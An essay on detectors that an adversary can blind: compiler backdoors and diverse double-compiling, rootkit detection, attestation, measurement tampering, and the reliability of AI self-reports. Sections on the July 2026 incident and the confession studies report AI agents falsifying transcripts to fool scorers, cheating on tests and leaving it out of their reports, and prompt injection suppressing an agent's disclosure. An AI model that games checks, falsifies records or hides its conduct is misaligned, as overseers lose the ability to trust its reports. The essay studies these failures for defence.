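Engineers can sometimes prove that a monitor has no missed alarms if they have a mathematical model of the system it watches. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) presents a way to do this. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states with known probabilities, while an observer sees only signals that depend on the state.

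In one example, a car can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor reads "icy" both on ice and off the road, so the latest reading alone can't distinguish the two, but the sequence of readings helps. The chance that the car is off the road is 10% after "dry, icy" and 13/22, or about 59%, after "dry, icy, icy".

The engineers set the acceptable risk at 25% and consider sequences of up to three readings. A monitor that raises an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row is then correct, because it flags every sequence with a risk above 25% and none with a risk below it. The proof covers every possible sequence in the model, not only those that someone tests. In other examples, the researchers' software produced monitors provably correct on as many as 10^22 sequences. Checking a monitor this way can still take too long, because the problem is coNP-complete and no known method is fast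 in every case.

Under the proof's definition of "no missed alarms", silence is correct whenever the risk is below the 25% limit, even if the car has already left the road. This happens in one out of ten cases with the readings "dry, icy", after which the monitor stays silent.

The proof also depends on the model's probabilities being right. Suppose the real chance of being off the road after "dry, icy" is 30% because the tyres are worn. The monitor should then raise an alarm, but it stays silent. The proof is still valid for the model, which no longer matches reality, so running it again would give the same result. To discover the error, someone would have to record where the car was when the sensor gave those readings.

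## When the attack reaches the monitor

An attacker who controls the computer running the company's email filter can silence the filter. The attacker might change the filter's program, give it harmless text instead of the real messages, or delete its alarms from the log. In all three cases, staff would see no alarms, just as on an ordinary quiet day.

An attacker's control over the filter can matter more than the filter's accuracy. Suppose again that 5% of messages are attacks, and that the filter catches 90% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless messages. An unflagged message then has a 0.5% chance of being an attack. Now suppose that 30% of attacks come from people who already control the filter's computer and always stop it from flagging their messages. The filter misses those attacks and a tenth of the rest, or 37% of all attacks, so the chance that an unflagged message is an attack rises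 to 1.9%. Even if the filter caught all the other attacks, the chance would still be 1.6%.

The filter's self-checks can't correct for an attack that reaches the monitor, because the attacker can falsify them too. An attacker who controls everything the monitor reads can make the readings look just as they would without an attack. The total variation distance between the two cases is then zero, so useful evidence has to come from something the attacker doesn't control.

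### Why reading the source code is not enough

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, which the computer runs. An auditor might read a filter's source code to check for a back door. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that this check can fail if someone has tampered with the compiler.

Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so programmers use the old version of a compiler to build the new one. Thompson gave a harmless example of what this makes possible. Suppose programmers want their C compiler to accept "\v" as a symbol for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source code and build a new compiler from it. They can then replace the number in the source with "\v", because the new compiler already translates "\v" as 11. The number no longer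 appears anywhere in the source, but each compiler builds it into the next.

A back door can survive in the same way. Thompson altered a C compiler to add a secret password to the Unix login program, and to add both alterations to any new C compiler it built. He could then remove the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but anyone who used the altered compiler to rebuild it from that clean source would get another compromised compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted code safe. He added that someone could tamper with other tools that handle programs, or with the hardware's built-in instructions, and that this would be even harder to find.

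Reading the executable instead is rarely practical, because compilers are large and change often. The tools for reading it may be compromised too. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson also altered the disassembler, the program that turns an executable into readable instructions, so that it would hide the attack.

Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed the attack. According to Wheeler, Thompson used the compiler against another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and nobody ever detected it. A set of personal notes called *Trusting Trust* says that someone noticed the compiler's executable growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If the notes are right, Thompson hadn't disguised the file's size, and that gave the attack away.

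### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Thompson's argument assumes that only one compiler is available. Henry Spencer suggested in 1998 that a second one could expose the attack, and Wheeler developed the idea into a method called diverse double-compiling.

Call the suspect compiler's executable A and its published source code s. Call the second compiler T, and write c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from s. The check has four steps:

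1. Compile s with A, and confirm that the result, c(s, A), is identical to A. This is a control, because the later comparison is hard to interpret if A can't reproduce itself.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will usually look different from A, because T translates source code in its own way. But if T translated s correctly, B behaves as s specifies, and so does A if nobody has tampered with it. Two compilers that behave identically produce identical output from the same source code, so C should match A exactly. If A contains a back door that isn't in s, C won't contain it, and A and C will differ.

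| Situation | Does A reproduce itself? | Does C match A? |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | Yes | Yes |
| A carries a hidden back door that copies itself | Yes | No |
| A and T carry the same hidden back door | Yes | Yes |
| A is honest, but its output includes the time | No | No |

The control alone can't rule out an attack, because a compromised compiler can reproduce itself perfectly, as in the second row. In the third row, T adds the back door to B, B adds it to C, and the check misses the attack.

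The method therefore assumes that T compiles s correctly. Wheeler allows T to be slow, or even malicious, as long as its malicious code doesn't affect this result. The computers that run the compilers and compare the files must also be free of tampering that would change the outcome. If several people repeated the check with different compilers and computers, an attacker would have to compromise all of them in compatible ways.

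Avoiding false alarms requires further assumptions. The compiler must always produce the same output from the same source and settings, and its source code must not depend on features that T handles differently. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) formally proves that a match means the executable corresponds to its source, and that, under these extra conditions, an honest compiler always produces a match. A mismatch may therefore be due to an ordinary defect. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. Several attempts with GCC that he had expected to work failed at first, and he and a colleague had to find out why.

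A match shows that the executable behaves as the source code specifies, which makes the source worth reading. Someone still has to read it to check whether it is harmless.

### Checking an operating system from outside

Security software usually reads disks and memory through the operating system. An intruder can alter the operating system so that it leaves the intruder's files out of the results. Software that hides an intruder this way is called a rootkit. A scanner that works perfectly can still find nothing because it never receives the hidden files, and running a better scanner on the same operating system doesn't solve the problem.

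Strider GhostBuster, which Yi-Min Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research described in 2005, treats hidden files as evidence of an attack. It first uses the running Windows system to list every file on the disk. The user then restarts the computer from a clean CD and lists the files again with the CD's software. If the first list has 80,000 files and the second has 80,003, the running system may have been hiding three. Some differences are innocent, because programs create files between the two scans.

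An intruder who hides files makes the lists differ, and an ordinary scanner can find files that aren't hidden. The comparison fails if the intruder's software exists only in memory, because that software disappears when the computer restarts.

Copilot, which Nick Petroni and colleagues at the University of Maryland presented in 2004, is a plug-in card with its own processor that checks a computer's memory while the computer is running. It reads the main memory without going through the operating system. The card repeatedly calculates a fingerprint of the parts of the operating system that shouldn't change, and compares it with one taken when the machine was clean. In tests it detected 12 real rootkits, each within 30 seconds of installation. It could miss an intruder who changed only the parts of memory that normally vary. In 2007 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed that on some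 computers an intruder could make such a card read different memory contents from those the processor was using.

With remote attestation, a computer has to prove to another machine what software it loaded. Before each program in the start-up sequence runs, the one before it calculates the program's fingerprint, m, and sends it to a security chip. The chip holds a running value, r, and updates it to

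r′ = H(r ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining the two values together and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Software can add to this record but can't set r to a value of its choice. If a malicious program loads third, the second program has already recorded its fingerprint, and nothing the malicious program does can take it back out without restarting the computer.

The outside machine, called the verifier, sends a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with r, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the verifier checks r against a list of approved software. An intruder can't replay an answer from before the attack, because it contains an older random number. The intruder can stop the computer from answering, so the verifier has to treat a missing answer as an alarm.

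Attestation shows which programs the computer loaded, but not what has happened to them since. If an attacker takes over an approved program while it is running, r stays the same and the machine still passes the verifier's check. But a legitimate software update changes r and causes a false alarm unless someone has updated the list.

All of these checks move the trust somewhere else:

| Check | Where the outside evidence comes from | What the operator still has to trust |
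|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | A second compiler | That the compilers don't share a back door, and that the computers used for the check are sound |
| Strider GhostBuster | The same disk, read from a clean CD | The CD, the built-in software that starts the computer, and the disk's electronics |
| Copilot | Memory, read by a separate card | The card, its connection to memory, and the fingerprint taken when the machine was clean |
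| Remote attestation | A record signed by a security chip | The chip and its maker, the first code that runs, and the list of approved software |

An operator gains from the exchange if the items in the right-hand column are harder to attack than the operating system. A read-only CD, or a chip with one small job, gives an intruder fewer opportunities than an operating system that has millions of lines of code and runs programs from many sources.

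### Sensors that an AI system can alter

The tampering described so far comes from an outside attacker. An AI system judged by its results could also tamper with the measurements of those results, which researchers call measurement tampering. If the sensors show no problem, there may be none, or the system may have altered the readings.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The owner watches through a camera and approves of whatever the AI does as long as the diamond stays in view. But the picture would look the same if someone stole the diamond and put a convincing image in front of the camera. An AI trained to keep the owner satisfied could learn to produce such images.

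Adding cameras helps only if they can't all be fooled together. Suppose the chance of a theft is 1%, and the camera shows an empty stand after 99.9% of thefts. A picture of the diamond lowers the chance of a theft to about 0.001%. If the thief can falsify the video feed in one theft out of five, the same picture lowers it only to about 0.2%. Adding nine more cameras to the same feed would leave it at 0.2%.

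The AI may have information that the camera lacks. To choose its actions, the AI has to predict what will happen in the vault, and those predictions may distinguish a real diamond from an image of one. Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious method is to collect situations in which people are sure of the answer and train the reporter to give that answer.

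Two reporters would do equally well in that training. One reports what the AI's own predictions imply about the diamond, and the other reports what a person looking at the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, and in those cases people can't provide correct answers to train on. Training might still favour the first reporter, for example if it is simpler than a model of human beliefs. Christiano and colleagues objected that the first reporter might not be simpler, because the AI could represent the world so differently from people that translating its predictions would be complicated. They considered a series of training strategies and found a possible failure for each. These worst-case arguments don't show how often such methods would fail in practice.

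*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the problem into a test with known answers. It contains four sets of text examples, one of them based on the diamond. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is to separate real successes from tampering in cases where all the measurements are positive. The researchers' techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best possible score.

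### Falsified transcripts in the July 2026 incident

Three years later, AI agents tried to falsify records during tests that weren't designed to measure tampering. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, which record their thoughts, their commands and the output. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but the agents put a great deal of work into deceiving one.

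Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%, contained commands or results that agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to have printed "SPOOFTEST". They found no agent that had managed to change its transcript afterwards.

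The true share is probably higher. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, and they later found several falsified transcripts that the search had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They acknowledged that more ambitious falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. They thought this unlikely because they would have expected to see attempts between the crude tests and a perfect deception. This is reasonable if the agents left traces while they were still improving.

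The investigators also had a second record of the same events, as GhostBuster has a second list of files. OpenAI gave them a copy of the improvised message board that the agents had used to communicate. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors in the transcripts. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Few of the agents that used the board were therefore missing from the transcripts, though many transcripts lacked small amounts of activity. This comparison tests whether the transcripts are complete, but it would not reveal a false result in them.

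OpenAI's own technical report on the incident is more reassuring. It also describes models sometimes trying to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but it states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI's claim covers only attempts that it observed, but it probably didn't miss the falsified transcripts, because it had supplied them and says that the outside investigation informed its own analysis. The graders and monitors might instead have used other records. That fits the grader for these tasks, which didn't check transcripts for cheating. However, Wijk and colleagues guessed that a scorer that did read transcripts would have used the same kind they had.

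The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if OpenAI meant that nobody had altered the logs themselves. The logging system could have accurately recorded the results it received even though those results were false, just as a camera can work correctly while pointed at a photograph of a diamond instead of a real one. If OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, they received false results, and OpenAI's statement is true only in this narrow sense.

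Other parts of the transcripts still showed what the agents were doing. The agents had to take visible steps before they could falsify anything, and they discussed their plans openly in their recorded reasoning. A monitor that read this reasoning could have caught them even where the results were false. OpenAI plans to use this kind of monitoring more, but it will stop working if agents learn to hide their intentions, as the models studied by Baker and colleagues did.

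OpenAI also concluded that operators should expect models to attack the controls themselves, and should use several independent controls. For transcripts, one such control would be a separate record of the commands that actually ran, kept on a machine the agents can't reach. Any command that appears in only one of the two records would need an explanation.

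## Language models reporting on their own failures

Asking the AI agent whether anything went wrong would be easier than keeping a separate record of every command, since a language model, unlike an email filter, can answer questions about itself. An answer of "no" works like a detector's silence. Its value as evidence depends on how often the model reports a real failure (s) and how often it reports one that didn't happen (f).

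An operator might ask a model how sure it is of an answer, whether its finished work contains a mistake, or whether someone has interfered with its internal state or instructions. Researchers test these abilities separately, and the results differ a good deal.

### Confidence in an answer

A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were fairly well calibrated on many multiple-choice questions. Companies now ask models to judge long pieces of work that the models have just produced, which is harder.

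In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software bugs and rate each fix from 0 to 10 for correctness. The software's tests served as the ground truth. When a model saw its fix in a new conversation, as text from a user, it rated a passing fix above a failing one about 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model gave the rating in the same response as the fix, this fell to 89%, mostly because it rated failing fixes higher.

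Telling a model that it had written the fix made little difference to its ratings. The ratings changed when the fix appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. This effect was much weaker when another model had written the fix, and more reasoning before the rating gave no consistent improvement. A developer who tests a self-checking model on a fixed set of other people's code will therefore overestimate how well it judges its own code, and may set the approval threshold too low.

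The errors can be large. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it read about the leak in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

### Mistakes in the model's own work

To find out why models leave mistakes uncorrected, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one version, a user's message contained the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

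1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of users' errors, but after only 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in its success rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. These models had the information needed to correct the errors, because they did so when the errors came from a user.

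Tsui traces the problem to the examples that developers use to train models to answer questions. These examples mostly show polished answers, and at least half contain none of the words that usually introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason at length had a small or even negative blind spot, so this weakness may matter less in current systems.

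Tsui could measure the blind spot because he had planted the errors and knew the right answers. He warns that its size reflects this design and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. He also collected errors that models had made on their own and left in their answers. When he showed a model these errors as if they came from a user, it caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This makes sense because models often can't recognise the errors they make by themselves. A company that asks a model to check its own work in a new conversation may therefore gain much less than the tests with planted errors suggest.

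Khullar and colleagues got much better results from new conversations, but their study included more recent models, and a model can rate a fix as bad without knowing how to repair it. Tsui's blind spot figures also don't measure how often a model would "correct" a right answer, because every problem in the main tests contained an error.

### Confessions

An agent can also notice a problem and leave it out of its report. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and said the work would be accepted once every test passed. No honest solution could pass all five tests, so Ozer and Nti could tell from the code whether an agent had cheated, without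 relying on its report.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts. Each percentage in the table is a share of the attempts in which that model cheated.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Explained the conflict clearly | Disclosed it at least partly | Recognised it but didn't disclose it |
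|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 18% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 36% | 60% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 29% | 59% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0% | 14% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 84% | 100% | 0% |

A report that mentions no problem would be good evidence of honest work if it came from Kimi K3 but almost no evidence if it came from Gemini 3.6 Flash, although the two reports might read the same. Partial disclosures are also easy to overlook. A keyword search found 95 reports that mentioned the conflict, while two AI judges agreed on 259. Many of the others used neutral phrases such as "calibration expectation" for the rule-breaking code.

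The agents were writing ordinary reports and might have admitted more if asked directly. The judges' verdicts are also somewhat doubtful, because one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among the models tested. It read the reports without the models' names, but Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author makes little difference, so hiding the names may not have removed any bias toward its own reports.

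Asking a model in advance how it would behave is even less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of the programming attempts. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own likely behaviour with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04, rising to 0.22 when the models were asked which of two situations was more likely to bring out a behaviour. The models also understated how often they behaved harmfully.

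Ozer and Nti examined confessions only in attempts where the agent had cheated, so they give no rate of false confessions. Other experiments show that the rate can be high. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in answer to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for 0% to 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no planted fault that confessed in detail to a troubling goal. The wording of the question largely determined the details.

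### Interference with the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models detect changes to their activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss that word and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern while it answered.

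A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before the concept word appeared in its answer, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same patterns didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which is evidence against injection simply making the model agreeable.

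Some of the failures show that a model can deny detecting a concept even when the concept appears in its answer. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Detection also depended on warning the model about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

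The 20% figure combines noticing an injection with naming it, so it can't be used as s for a plain denial. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), a replication with models that can also read images, reports the two separately. Google's Gemma 3 27B reported 44.7% of 150 injections when shown a blank grey image. It raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

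If 50 of 1,000 sessions involved an injection of this kind, Gemma would deny about 28 of the 50 and correctly answer no in about 947 of the other 950. About 28 of its 975 denials would be wrong, so a denial would lower the probability of an injection from 5% to 2.8%. An admission would be much stronger evidence, raising the probability to 88%.

The benefit shrinks if the image shows an unrelated object. Gemma then detected only 15.3% of injections, so a denial lowers the probability of an injection only to 4.3%. Rewording the prompt could make the test useless. With one paraphrase, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93% of object pictures when nothing had been injected. It was naming associations with what it saw, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

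Some models detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the concepts before asking the model about them. The model almost always answered no, but the researchers found a strong signal for "yes" inside the model that faded in the last few layers. When they gave the model a document about how introspection might work, its average probability of answering yes after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

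This may be partly because developers train models to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a group of internal features in Gemma that promote "no" as the default answer unless other features suppress them. When the researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, it detected far more injections but also raised more false alarms. The version of Gemma trained only to predict text reported an injection about equally often whether or not one had occurred.

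The table applies the earlier calculation to each pair of rates, starting from a 5% chance of an injection.

| Model and condition | Says yes after an injection | Says yes without one | Chance of an injection after a "no" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, blank image | 44.7% | 0.3% | 2.8% | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Gemma, unrelated object in view | 15.3% | 0.3% | 4.3% | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
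| Gemma, text only | 10.8% | 0% | 4.5% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma, refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 2.0% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma, trained only to predict text | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | 5.0–5.2% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Qwen, no explanation | 0.3% | 0.2% | 5.0% | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
| Qwen, explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 3.1% | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |

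Even in the best row, a denial lowers the chance of an injection by only three fifths. That row also has more false alarms than any other except the version trained only to predict text, and an admission raises the chance of an injection to only about 32%. The strength of the injection and the wording of the question varied between experiments, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

### What the injection tests measure

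Models that pass these tests may be detecting only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

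An alarm that responds to any irregularity could still be useful to an operator. Singh and colleagues' result matters more for deciding what to do after the model reports a problem, because the model can't distinguish someone altering its activations from someone sending it a strange prompt.

In smaller models, even a "yes" may be meaningless. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made small models more likely to answer yes in general, even when asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

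*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight openly available models and found that none came close to producing usable reports. The study first checked its test on a model trained to report interference, and the test registered a strong signal. This makes the negative result more convincing than one from a test that might be unable to detect the ability.

The researchers planted the interference behind all these rates, so they knew when a denial was wrong. This interference was also unusual, because someone who sends a malicious email to an AI assistant normally has no access to its activations and attacks it through the text it reads. Gemma's 44.7% therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an assistant would admit that it had followed an instruction hidden in an email.

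### Why manipulation weakens a denial

An ordinary mistake doesn't necessarily give a model any reason to hide it, but a successful prompt injection may affect the model's report as well as its actions, because the model produces both from text that includes the attacker's instructions. If those instructions can make the model forward a confidential file, they may also make it leave the file out of its summary. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recorded one successful attack on the more capable models it tested, and the agent reported only that its ordinary task had succeeded.

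Suppose 25 of 1,000 sessions contain an ordinary failure and another 25 contain a manipulation. The agent admits 60% of the ordinary failures but only 5% of the manipulations. If staff resolve every failure the agent admits, about 10 ordinary failures and 24 manipulations remain. Manipulations rise from half of all failures to about 70% of those remaining. These rates are invented, but the same shift occurs whenever a model admits accidents more readily than attacks.

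A model's denial can even be evidence that it was manipulated. Suppose a model falsely confesses to wrongdoing in 20% of harmless sessions and denies it in the other 80%, while an attacker's instructions make it deny wrongdoing in every manipulated session. The negative likelihood ratio is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a denial raises a 5% probability of manipulation to about 6.2%.

A model may judge its own work too kindly even if the attacker never asks it to hide anything. In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues added comments to program files that led models to write insecure code, and kept only the fixes that were insecure. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a fix when it appeared as the model's own work as when it appeared in a new conversation. Asking a fresh copy of the model to review the work therefore helps, provided the copy doesn't also read the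 attacker's instructions.

### AI reviewers that believe what they read

A review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that a separate AI reviewer can also be misled. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research analysed the agents' transcripts with AI models similar to those involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, according to The Indian Express. "I would say that the dominant thing was it was very credulous," he added.

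The agents used private terms such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned", which often confused the AI reviewers. An agent was "poisoned" if it had seen the solution to its task in a way it thought would disqualify it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the newspaper that no single AI could read all the data, so the reviewers could form wrong impressions and pass them on to the investigators. Wijk and colleagues found that the classifier they used to sort the agents' messages was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories.

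Wijk's remark doesn't show how often the reviewers were wrong, or whether their similarity to the agents caused their errors. Any reviewer that relies on an agent's account of its own actions can be misled by that account. A model from another company might have been harder to mislead, although different models can make the same errors.

Removing the agents' reasoning from the transcripts would protect a reviewer from their arguments but would also hide the plans the agents discussed there. The reviewer could instead use the reasoning for leads and check each claim against records the agents didn't write, such as a separate log of their commands.

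### Cheap reports and untested denials

There is still a good case for collecting self-reports, because asking an extra question takes little effort and models seem to be getting better at answering. The most capable models in Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best. Reasoning models have lost most of the blind spot that Tsui measured. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a small addition to Gemma that was trained on some concepts improved detection of other concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Researchers who rely on a model's untrained answers may therefore underestimate what it could report.

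Sceptics can reply that these gains apply to the kinds of failure researchers have tested, and may not carry over to a different model or question. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, the explanatory document that helped Qwen reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Lindsey also found no strong relationship between capability and performance among the Claude models other than Opus 4 and 4.1.

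The case for self-reports is strongest when a model admits a failure, because someone can investigate the admission. If the company's email assistant says that a message tried to redirect it, staff can check that message. If the assistant says that no message did, the company has no reason to think an attack much less likely until someone has measured how often this assistant admits to attacks that succeeded.

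## Testing a detector with planted attacks

The company can find out how much its filter misses by planting attacks of its own. A tester writes harmless imitations of malicious emails, sends them in with the ordinary mail and keeps a list of them. If the filter doesn't flag an email on the list, the tester knows the filter missed an attack, which the filter's own log could not show.

What the test measures depends on where the attacks enter. Feeding attacks straight into the filter measures only its sensitivity, s. Sending them by email from outside also tests whether messages reach the filter and whether anyone notices its alarms. In the earlier example, staff noticed only about half of all attacks, although the filter caught 69.4% of those it examined. A tester who sent attacks from outside would find the lower figure, and could then trace each unnoticed attack to find which step failed.

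### Error seeding

Programmers have used planted bugs in this way since the early 1970s. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting bugs in a program to estimate how many of its original bugs remained. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) describes a procedure in which someone adds bugs to the code without telling the testers, then records what share of them the testers find. Suppose the testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 original ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, those 40 are about 80% of the original bugs, so the program started with about 50 and about 10 remain.

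Around the same time, the programmer Gerald Weinberg recommended seeding as a cure for overconfidence. He borrowed the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system that used it to keep radar operators alert.

The same arithmetic works for the email filter. Suppose the company plants 200 attacks in a month and the filter catches 150, so s is 75%. In the same month, staff confirm 40 real attacks among the other alarms. If real attacks are as hard to catch as planted ones, there were about 53 real attacks (40/0.75), and the filter missed about 13 of them.

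A different set of 200 attacks would have given a slightly different result. The standard error of s is

√(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 69% to 81%. Dividing 40 by each end of this interval gives a total of 49 to 58 real attacks, of which the filter missed 9 to 18.

That range is still too narrow, because even if s were exactly 75%, the filter wouldn't catch exactly three quarters of the real attacks every month. Including this variation widens the range to roughly 44 to 63 attacks, or 4 to 23 misses. Planting 2,000 attacks instead of 200 would narrow it only to about 45 to 62, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of real attacks.

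A wrong assumption about how hard real attacks are to detect can distort the estimate more than either source of random error. If real attacks are subtler than planted ones and the filter catches only half of them, then 40 caught attacks imply 40 missed ones, far outside the calculated range. Planting more attacks of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error.

### Threats projected into luggage

Airports have tested whether planted threats are as hard to find as real ones. The detectors are screeners, the security officers who examine X-ray images of baggage. A system called threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictitious, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener doesn't press the button, the system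 records a miss. Many countries require airports to use such systems, according to *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get baggage containing real prohibited items past the X-ray screeners. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. They did better on the projected images, so their results on those images overstated how well they would detect real items.

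The projections were still useful for comparing screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. A planted test can therefore rank detectors correctly while overestimating the sensitivity of all of them.

Some of the projected images may have been easy to spot because the system places the threat at random in the bag, which sometimes looks artificial. Buser and colleagues cite a separate study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, in which screeners at an international airport thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Screeners may also have recognised images they had seen before. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images a year, while the average screener saw about 1,650 projections over the four years. Detection of projected threats improved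 during that time, but we can't tell from the data how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from recognising old images. Developers can give an email filter the same advantage by training it on attacks they later use to test it.

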